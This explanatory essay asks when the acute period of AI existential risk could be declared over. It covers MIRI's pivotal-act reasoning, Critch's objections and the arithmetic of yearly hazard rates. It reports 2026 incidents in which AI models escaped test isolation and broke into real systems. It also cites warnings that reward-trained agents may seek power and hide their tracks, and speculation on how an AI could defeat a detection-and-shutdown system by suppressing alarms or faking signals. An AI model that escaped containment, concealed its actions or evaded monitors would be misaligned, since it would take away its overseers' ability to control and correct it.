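# When the acute period of AI risk could be declared over, and the danger of declaring it too early

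## What the acute risk period is and what declaring it over would change

The acute risk period is the time during which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) carries a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so that people must act under time pressure. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think humanity is already in this period. If they are right, governments and companies will eventually have to judge whether it has ended, and their judgment will affect laws, budgets, treaties and the pace of AI development.

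An early account of the idea comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from the outcome it hoped for. Humanity should eventually work out what the best long-run future would be and bring it about. At present nobody can describe that future with much confidence, and anyone who rushes to fix one vision of it in place is likely to make catastrophic mistakes. People therefore need a stable period in which to gain knowledge and better judgement. Such a period cannot begin while artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, threatens a catastrophe within a few decades. A threat that close forces quick decisions, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions made in a hurry to turn out very badly. So the acute risk has to end first. (The post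 sets this inside a longer chain of steps that reaches down to the design of the first AGI systems.)

This is a fairly modest standard for ending the acute risk period, since it could be met with part of the alignment problem still unsolved, provided that nobody was about to cause a catastrophe in the meantime. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, even in situations unlike its training. MIRI left fully solving alignment for completely autonomous AI to the stable period.

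The philosopher Toby Ord set a stricter standard in *The Precipice* (2020). He uses the term "existential security" for a state in which existential risk, from AI or anything else, is low and stays low. It has to stay low because even a small yearly risk adds up over enough centuries. A world that had stopped all dangerous AI projects for twenty years might have left the acute risk period in MIRI's sense and still be far from existential security. Anyone who announces that the danger is over could mean either, and listeners may well assume the stronger meaning.

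Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. In *The Problem*, a later statement of MIRI's position, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligence to follow quickly once AI reaches human-level generality. This expectation creates time pressure because the interval between a system people can manage and one they cannot might be short.

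### The fact and the declaration

Whether the risk has durably fallen is a fact about the world, though nobody can measure it directly. A declaration is an official or widely accepted statement that the acute risk period is over, which people rely on when they decide to relax safety measures. An executive's remark in an interview that the danger has passed is not a declaration by itself, but it starts to work as one when a legislature cuts a budget or a rival company drops a precaution because of it.

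The fact and the declaration can come apart, which gives four cases.

| | Someone declares the period over | Nobody does, or only long afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk has durably fallen** | Correct declaration | Overdue declaration |
| **The risk is still high** | Premature declaration | Correct caution |

Declaring the acute risk period over too early loosens protections that people still need, while waiting too long keeps restrictions, and any emergency powers that came with them, in place after they are no longer needed.

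People living through one of these cases may find it hard to tell which one they are in. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is 5%. If a government declares the danger over, there is still a 95% chance that the year passes without a catastrophe, and during that year the mistake will look just like a correct declaration. Justified caution is also hard to distinguish from waiting too long, because in both cases the restrictions and their burdens continue and no disaster occurs. The case for a declaration therefore needs evidence about why the risk is low, beyond the fact that nothing has gone wrong yet.

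### Four ways to survive, and the evidence each would call for

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a way to sort that evidence. They start with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and each can fail in two main ways. They define survival as humanity avoiding extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy over a few thousand years. They do not count it as doom if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

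In the first story, a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. Evidence for it would be a lasting stall in AI capabilities and an explanation of why the stall can't be overcome. The stall would also have to come early enough, because, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, millions of merely human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be dangerous without any superintelligence. They add that the usual reasons to expect a stall, such as a shortage of human-written training data, apply more to the next few decades than to millennia. AI capabilities rose fast throughout 2026, so this story has little support at present.

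In the second story, a cultural plateau, humanity bans the dangerous research through a moratorium, a binding national or international halt to a class of AI development. The ban might cover only systems more powerful than today's, all machine learning, or, in the most radical version, programming itself. Judging whether the acute period was over would require evidence about whether states and companies comply, whether anyone is working in secret, and whether the ban would hold for generations. The obstacles are that decision-makers disagree about the danger, the technology is lucrative, and whoever stops first may only hand the lead to a rival.

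Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents could overcome some of these obstacles, but only if people blame the AI itself and see no easy fix. Events in 2026 suggest that these conditions are hard to meet. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Hall recounts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Anthropic at first described its incidents more as operational failures than as alignment failures, and only in September, after finding a fourth, emphasized the models' own reckless reasoning. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, the two companies paused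 some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, a repair that falls far short of a ban.

In the third story, AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues call this alignment, though their definition is weaker than the one given above. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics and ignored people would count as aligned. Evidence would have to show what a system's goals are, and that they stay harmless when the system gains power or meets untested conditions. It would also have to cover later systems. Cappelen and colleagues point out that if a system harmlessly left for outer space, its developers would go back to work on one they could use. They add that powerful systems could come into conflict with people because they would compete for scarce resources and might resist human attempts to control them.

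The last story is oversight: dangerous AI exists, but people reliably detect it and switch it off. The natural evidence is a measurement of how often detectors and shutdown mechanisms fail against systems that are trying to get past them. That rate would have to be very low, because every safety tool depends on something fallible, such as a tired reviewer or a faulty switch, and small risks accumulate over many systems and many years. New capabilities may also appear before safety methods catch up with them. Cappelen and colleagues add that as long as systems seem safe, developers go on making them more powerful. A declaration based on good oversight could therefore encourage development that makes the oversight obsolete.

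The paper treats the four stories as layers of protection. It estimates the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies the four results. The table gives the paper's worked examples, and its middle columns show the chance that each layer holds.

| Imagined forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
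| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how sensitive the total is to the estimate for each layer. A forecaster who raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% for all four layers cuts the estimated danger by a factor of 625, enough to turn a case for emergency measures into a case for ending them. The calculation also requires conditional judgements, which ordinary evidence seldom supplies. For example, a good record of monitoring well-behaved models is weak evidence that the same monitoring would work on a model with hostile goals.

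### The measures a declaration would put in question

Government AI institutes are the most exposed to a declaration that the acute period is over, because they assess new models for danger and their budgets depend on lawmakers believing that the danger exists. In June 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to write the federal AI standards office into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By November the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its connection to the White House had become a worry because its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for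 AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) adds that the division is tiny, lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. All this happened without any declaration that the acute period was over. Safety measures can weaken for other reasons, but a declaration would give their opponents another argument against them.

Companies have their own safety frameworks, which set out what to test and what precautions to take before they build or release a more capable model. Outside assessors already find these frameworks weak. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades company policies and practices in its AI Safety Index. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that in the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI received a C. Both got a D+ for existential safety. Voluntary frameworks would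 be among the easiest measures to drop if the acute period were declared over.

Declaring the acute period over could also affect incident reporting. In September 2026 OpenAI announced six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026). If a premature declaration led companies to stop looking for such behaviour, or to stop publishing it, there would be less evidence to show that the declaration was a mistake.

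Governments restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips, and researchers have proposed monitoring how buyers use them. Cappelen and colleagues mention such monitoring as a way to enforce a ban. States also use export controls to compete with each other, so these controls might well survive a declaration that ended other measures. Proposed treaties are more vulnerable to a declaration. It could stop a moratorium from ever coming into force, because governments would lose the main reason to accept its burdens.

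### Where things stood in autumn 2026

Senior researchers said publicly that autumn that the danger was near. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, and that he did not call the work fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

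Other employees of the leading companies later expressed similar alarm. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects the views of nine of them, including Anna Wang of Anthropic, who saw no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called a 10% chance of extinction reasonable. The collection includes only people who shared the alarm, so it cannot show how common their view is.

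Paul Christiano's statement is the most useful on timing because it gives reasons and figures for short periods. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led alignment work at OpenAI and safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. On joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, described a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and called that risk acute. He gave two main reasons. First, AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in nearly a decade. Second, developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide their tracks. Christiano believed recent incidents had shown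 that this danger was more than theoretical.

Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. This implies a risk of roughly 6% in each of the second and third years, so on this view the danger was still rising. By mid-November his estimate for the coming year had gone up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that the risk of an AI takeover looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He was speaking as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano also said that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year without a slowdown, and that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping such a system under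 control.

All these numbers are personal judgements. Christiano wrote in September that the figures did not come from a model that yields precise or stable estimates, and the change within ten weeks supports this. The forecasters also describe different events. Hubinger's estimate is for the death of all humans, while Christiano's is for a permanent loss of control, after which most people could die. Anyone who wants to show that the risk has fallen will need to say which of these risks they mean.

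Security specialists interpreted the same summer's events differently. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. He granted that alignment looks much harder to work on, and declined to predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warned that thousands of coordinated agents would eventually find a way through defences. If the problem is mainly one of security, the protections might never have a natural end date, because defenders have to maintain them for as long as attackers keep improving.

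## The view that one decisive achievement ends the period

Some researchers picture the acute risk period ending with a single event, in which somebody brings about a change so large that nobody can afterwards build an AI system that causes an existential catastrophe. Humanity can then take its time over everything else. MIRI's 2017 chain of reasoning is an early and unusually explicit version of this view. Its first steps, described above, are that a good long-run future needs a stable period and that a stable period needs an end to the acute risk. The remaining steps concern how that could happen.

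MIRI did not intend to carry out these steps itself. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well.

### From the end of acute risk back to the first AGI

MIRI expected that ending the acute risk would require a technology that could stop anyone from causing an AI catastrophe. It thought several future technologies might do this, but expected AGI to arrive before any of them. It therefore thought the most likely route was to have early AGI systems develop the technology. These task-directed systems would carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering jobs and would not decide for themselves how the world should go.

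MIRI expected alignment to be very hard and each extra capability to make it harder, so it arrived at the idea of a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. Some readers took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers could do a little safety work and then press ahead. Bensinger clarified that developers should over-engineer the system for safety as well as keep its abilities to the minimum, and that a good plan should still fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than they intended.

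MIRI thought an "operationally adequate" project could build such a thing if it had a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. The project would also need tight security, unpublished research, ample resources, a heavy emphasis on alignment and "trustworthy command". Bensinger explained that trustworthy command means everyone in the chain of command understands the danger, and non-technical managers cannot interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project.

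The developers would also have to understand what problems each part of their system is working on, how the parts interact, and which assumptions their case for safety depends on, and then check those assumptions. Any change to the system would have to preserve this understanding. MIRI did not expect most approaches to AGI to allow this level of understanding without delays of several years, so the last step in the chain was for leading researchers to choose designs early that are comparatively easy to understand and align.

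In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions. The leading companies have since taken a different approach, training large neural networks whose workings they can only partly explain, which MIRI now describes as "grown, not crafted". The chain may still correctly describe what success would take, but its last steps look further off than they did when MIRI wrote it.

### What makes an act pivotal

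Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the decisive achievement a "pivotal act". His definition, recounted in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (Raemon, 2022), covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He made the term narrow because people are tempted to apply it to anything that helps a little. An AI that advanced mathematics would not qualify, even if better mathematics made alignment research somewhat easier. An AI that copied human researchers into computers and ran them at high speed might qualify, since they could do decades or centuries of alignment work while little time passed outside.

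In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that humanity needs such an act because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build dangerous AI. He guessed that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If the leader builds only a weak and harmless system, one of the others will build a stronger one. He concludes that the leader has to use its AGI, while few rivals have one, to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AGI.

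Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is to burn all graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI. He does not advocate this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take. He also argues that there is no "weak" pivotal act, one that an AI too limited to be dangerous could perform, because other actors would resist being stopped, and if there were an easy way to stop them, people could use it today without AGI. The act would therefore be a gamble, and Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carried it out with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

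A delay of a few years does not count as a pivotal act, because the same danger returns when the delay ends. Raemon wrote the post partly to object to people using the term for delays of years or even decades. One commenter added that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a second plan that needs only that much time. For example, if some project would secure the future provided that humanity survived six years after the first AGI, a six-year delay would be enough. The commenter still preferred acts that let people delay for as long as they need, because predictions that researchers will do something very novel within a set number of years often fail.

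### What would show that the act had worked

The sign that the period has ended is that no remaining actor can build a catastrophic system, whatever its intentions. Good intentions are not enough because they can change and a newcomer may not share them. The table applies this test to some events that people might mistake for the end of the period.

| Event | Would it end the acute risk period on this view? | Why |
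|---|---|---|
| Every leading developer promises to stop | No | Chips and algorithms improve, and weaker groups catch up |
| One developer builds a safe but weak AI | No | It does nothing to stop a rival's stronger system |
| Somebody destroys all advanced chips once | Not by itself | Factories can make more |
| A ten-year halt with no plan for using the time | No | The danger is back in the eleventh year |
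| A ten-year halt in which researchers solve alignment | Possibly | They must finish in time, and every developer must use the solution |
| A lasting ability to find and stop any dangerous project | Yes, while it lasts | Nobody could complete a catastrophic system |

A government could test the last of these directly by giving a skilled team money and secrecy, telling it to start a forbidden project, and seeing how far the team got before somebody stopped it. Repeated failure by such teams would be better evidence than a list of companies that had signed a pledge, though a state with far greater resources might still succeed.

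### Whether the attempt is itself dangerous

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objects to a single developer pursuing a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that one project probably will if the world lets projects multiply. But he denies that the first developer should therefore forcibly shut down the others by hacking them, destroying their hardware, running media campaigns against them or threatening them.

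Critch's main reason is that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. Employees change jobs and talk. Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. The project would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent, and he expects such people to end up distrusting one another too. If the team acquired a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could respond.

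Critch thinks developers have a better option. On the way to AGI, they will discover surprising capabilities, which they can demonstrate to influential outsiders who did not believe in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. He wants humanity to have some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI companies to plan it.

In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch argues that many institutions could produce the same result piece by piece, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed all this, it would be a pivotal act, but several states and companies could instead each design, build or install a part of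 it. Critch admits that the coordination would be very difficult and does not predict success.

Yudkowsky replied beneath the post that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, control the pulse devices and deal with countries that refused to take part. A commenter on Critch's first post wrote that people who favour unilateral acts have considered governments but doubt that anyone can persuade them to act, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan."

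Much of this disagreement is about whether evidence would persuade outsiders to act in time, and 2026 provided a partial test. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that Anthropic found its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and in April announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. This is close to what Critch had in mind. OpenAI was slower. Its agents began escaping their confines in May, but the company disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August an outside investigation showed that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. By mid-September, no worldwide arrangement of the kind Critch or Yudkowsky describes had followed.

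The test in the table still applies despite Critch's objection, since a pivotal process would succeed if it left nobody able to build a catastrophic system. But such a process would make the end of the period harder to recognize, because protections would arrive in different countries over many years and there would be no single day on which the danger obviously stopped.

### Pressure that remains after the rivals are gone

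MIRI wanted the acute risk to end so that people would no longer have to make irreversible decisions in a hurry. Thomas Cederborg doubts that removing competitors would achieve this, because "internal time pressure" could remain among the people left in control. His post *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (2024) describes a scenario with deliberately generous assumptions. A group repeatedly enhances its own intelligence, trying each new method on only a quarter of its members. They build a limited AI that copies their minds into computers, gives them unlimited time to think and permanently removes the threat from every rival project. A majority of the group can vote to launch a "sovereign" AI, which would then reorganize the world. A majority can also take away a member's vote.

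The newest generation then realizes that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they will probably disenfranchise it. Its best chance of influencing the future is to persuade everyone to launch an existing design for the sovereign AI immediately, before anyone has studied it in depth. Its members might well succeed, because they are the most capable minds in the group.

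The design could have a serious flaw. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Cederborg argues that this version would give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and that nobody noticed the flaw for years although the proposal was fairly prominent.

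Cederborg grants that each detail makes the story less likely, and his second example needs fewer of them. In it, ordinary voters control the limited AI, and a two-thirds majority can launch a sovereign AI. One side has the votes today but loses a little support every year, so it has a reason to launch now, even if it would like more time to check the design.

One reader replied that an act that does not buy ample time is by definition not pivotal. Another answered that Yudkowsky's definition also includes events that drastically raise the chance of success, as Cederborg's limited AI would. Neither reply resolves a more important practical problem. When the last rival loses its ability to build dangerous AI, nobody yet knows whether the people in control will be patient. A sound declaration would also need evidence that they will be, such as rules under which no faction gains by moving first.

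### Keeping the safe state safe

A third objection is that a safe state, once achieved, still needs upkeep. Yudkowsky accepts much of this. In *AGI Ruin*, he compares an AGI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

One of Raemon's commenters argued against the idea of a pivotal act by analogy with nuclear power. Engineers make a plant safe mainly with layers of defence that keep failures from spreading, and rarely with a single heroic intervention. The commenter also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. A defender replied that AGI is new in history, and that people can't use a general rule about complex systems to tell when a situation is an exception. This fairly answers the demand for precedents, but it does not remove the need for upkeep.

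The discussion of Critch's immune system shows how demanding the upkeep could be. One participant argued that a system for detecting rogue AI would have to process huge amounts of information with complex, constantly updated software, which a very capable AI could probably hack. The AI might suppress the alarm, shield some computers from the pulses, or fake the signal that the pulses had fired. Another participant worried about false alarms, especially if the system fired on equipment in a country that had never agreed to it.

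Defenders of the view can reply that the safe state only has to last until people have solved alignment well enough to do without it. This is easier to defend than a promise of permanent safety, but it turns the single achievement into a task for institutions that may have to last for decades.

### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI itself no longer puts its main hope in an AI-assisted rescue. By late 2020 its leaders had concluded that the research push they began in 2017 had largely failed. In a March 2023 essay in *TIME*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, Yudkowsky called for governments to close all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the compute that anyone worldwide, including a military, may use to train an AI. He wanted states to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

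The same year, MIRI began putting an international agreement and public communication ahead of research. It said this was because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It still thought the policy route was unlikely to work, but better than every other plan it knew of.

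The change has lasted. MIRI (2025) described a communications team that warns of the danger and a governance team that works out how to stop the race. By then MIRI had also published a draft international agreement that included conditions for lifting its restrictions. Bensinger and colleagues maintain that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would be expected to cause human extinction, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. To answer doubts about whether China would cooperate, MIRI has compiled statements made since 2017 in which Chinese officials and prominent figures express a wish to coordinate on AI. These statements are encouraging but commit China to very little.

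A halt would not pass the test that Yudkowsky's earlier argument implies. In 2022 he wrote that if powerful actors all hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. His 2023 proposal would partly address this by lowering the limit on training compute as algorithms improved. But people would still know how to make chips and train models, so a halt would delay the danger without ending it. A second step would still be needed. For MIRI, this could be much better knowledge of alignment or, as Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares prefer, people with enhanced intelligence who could then solve the problem. MIRI also acknowledged that regulators might find it hard to tell when it was safe to proceed.

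## The view that the yearly risk must fall and keep falling

Other writers judge safety over the whole future, by how large the risk is in each coming year and what those risks add up to, rather than looking for a single day on which the danger stops. Suppose monitors can find and stop every dangerous AI project today, but have a small chance of failing each year. On the decisive-achievement view, the acute risk period is over while the monitoring works, but on this second view it may not be, because the small chances accumulate.

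The basic quantity is the yearly risk, or hazard rate: the probability of a catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened before. If r₁ is the risk in the first year, r₂ the risk in the second and so on, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

The chance of surviving a span of years is the product of the chances of getting through each one. When the yearly risks are small, this product is close to e^(−R), where R is the sum of those risks and e is about 2.718. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call R the cumulative risk and show that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if R is finite.

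### Three possible futures

The table compares three paths the yearly risk could follow and gives the chance that humanity survives to the end of each period.

| Yearly risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% each year | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 87% | 0% |

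The constant risk starts at a tenth of the level of the other two, but it never falls. Over 1,000 years it adds up to 1, which leaves a survival chance of about 37%.

On the second path, the yearly risks are 1%, 0.95%, 0.9025% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 20%, however many years pass. Nearly all the danger comes in the first century, so people who get through it can expect to be safe from then on.

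On the third path, the risk also falls every year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on), but its sum has no limit. The third and fourth years together add more than 0.5%, as do the next four years and the next eight. Each further doubling adds at least another 0.5%, so the total eventually passes any number, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. To avoid this, the yearly risk has to fall fast enough for the sum to converge, meaning that the total stays below some fixed number forever.

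"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. On the third path, the chance of survival takes roughly 10³⁰ years to fall to one half, and it stays higher than on the second path for more than 200 million years. Whether the sum converges matters to people who care about the whole future of humanity, but a government thinking about the next few centuries would do better to ask how large the sum is over that time.

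If a risk shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, the yearly risks add up to roughly the first year's risk divided by the rate of decline, so the rate of decline matters as much as the starting level. If the 1% risk shrank by only 1% a year, the chance of surviving for ever would be 37% instead of 82%. A risk that began at 10%, close to Christiano's November estimate for the coming year, would have to halve every year to leave a survival chance of about 81%.

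This suggests defining the end of the acute risk period more exactly, as the point when the total risk over all future years falls below a level that people accept. On the second path, the remaining risk is about 7% after 20 years and 1.5% after 50, and it drops below 1% after 59. Declaring the period over is therefore a forecast that depends on the rate of decline continuing, and years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that it will.

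The same arithmetic applies to proposals that cap the risk. Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, has proposed limiting the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example to 1% a month. For one company, this comes to about 11% over a year. If four companies operated at the limit and their risks were independent, the yearly figure would be about 38%. Even a single company operating at the limit for ten years would create about a 70% chance of catastrophe. The cap therefore makes sense only for a short, dangerous period, which is how the group intends it. The group estimates that at full speed AI would take 18 months to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. A company that complied with the cap throughout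 would still not have shown that the acute period was over.

### What existential security requires

Ord's description of existential security, a state in which risk "is low and stays low", does not quite meet the test of convergence. A constant risk of 0.1% a year fits this description by most everyday standards, but under it humanity would survive only about 1,000 years on average.

Ord is aware of this, and his fuller account in *The Precipice* is stricter. He wants humanity to make this century's risk very low and then keep reducing it. In his example, the risk is 1% in the first century and falls by a tenth each century after that, which gives humanity a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last about 100 more centuries on average.

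"Keep reducing it" is still too weak if taken literally, because the yearly risk on the third path in the table keeps falling, yet its sum is infinite. Ord also proposes a strict risk budget for humanity's entire future, of which each generation may use only a little. Staying within that budget would keep the sum finite.

EA Forum's *Existential security* defines the term more briefly as "a stable state of negligible existential risk". A stable risk can be acceptable if humanity's future will end for other reasons, such as the stars dying. Over a billion years, a constant risk of one in a trillion per year adds up to 0.1%. The risk from natural catastrophes is a more practical benchmark. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that such catastrophes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. Once the risk from AI was well below that, reducing it further would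 make little difference to how long humanity could expect to last. A yearly risk of 0.1% would still be too high, at about 870 times the estimate's upper bound.

Ord divides the route to existential security into preserving humanity's potential, by getting out of immediate danger, and protecting it, by building lasting safeguards. Ending the acute risk period belongs mainly to the first task. A government could honestly declare the first task complete when the second had barely begun, as long as it acknowledged how little of the second had been done.

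### The time of perils and the missing reason

The arithmetic shows how the yearly risk would have to fall, but gives no reason to expect that it will. Many people who worry about existential risk nevertheless hold the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now, will stay high for perhaps a few centuries, and will then drop to a low level if humanity survives. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilizations gain the power to destroy themselves, and that some limit what they do and survive while others perish. The acute risk period is a similar idea, but it concerns AI and a shorter time.

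The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this hypothesis needs much better support than it has received. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) shows that the value of preventing a catastrophe depends heavily on it. If existential risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. Preventing a catastrophe in this century then gains rather little, because another is likely to follow soon. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time.

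He then calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century, the cut is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 0.01%, it is worth about 160. But if the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century with either later risk. People who think that the risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable must therefore also believe that the perilous period will end soon and that the risk will then be at least a few hundred times lower.

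Thorstad sees a tension between thinking that the risk is high now and expecting it to fall. People usually think the risk is high because humans have invented technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs a further reason, and Thorstad examines several.

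One reason given for expecting the risk to fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may yet acquire patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why this should happen quickly or how it would cut the risk by so much. He considers unity as an example. A united world would care about everyone's survival, while a large country now cares mainly about its own people. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a united world would have less than seven times the population of either. Even compared with a country that has 5% of the world's people, it would have only twenty times as many. This is a rough argument, since caring twenty times as much could reduce the risk by more or less than a factor of twenty. Still, it shows how far familiar political improvements fall short of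 reducing the risk several hundredfold.

Another suggestion is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. Thorstad agrees that this would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. A small colony on Mars would do little to stop a superintelligence that had taken control of Earth.

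Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself will end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This omission matters because that argument is close to MIRI's original hope, and it means his paper does not show that AI cannot bring about the drop in risk. The paper does give a standard for declaring that the risk has fallen. Whoever does so should name the cause, explain why it is large enough, and say why it will last.

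### Whether richer societies will buy enough safety

The most developed answer to Thorstad's challenge comes from economics. Aschenbrenner proposed a first version in 2019, and he and Trammell later rebuilt it. They argue that safety is a luxury. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have a better future to lose, so they will give up more to protect it. Existential risk could therefore rise with technology at first and later fall. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists expect for pollution.

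In their model, technology (A) sets the most that a society could consume. A planner chooses what share of this (x) people actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, and α and β are positive numbers that set how strongly the risk responds to technology and to the share consumed. Better technology raises the risk unless the planner lowers x. The model assumes that β is larger than α. This means that a society can always reduce the risk by keeping its consumption where it is and spending all further gains on safety.

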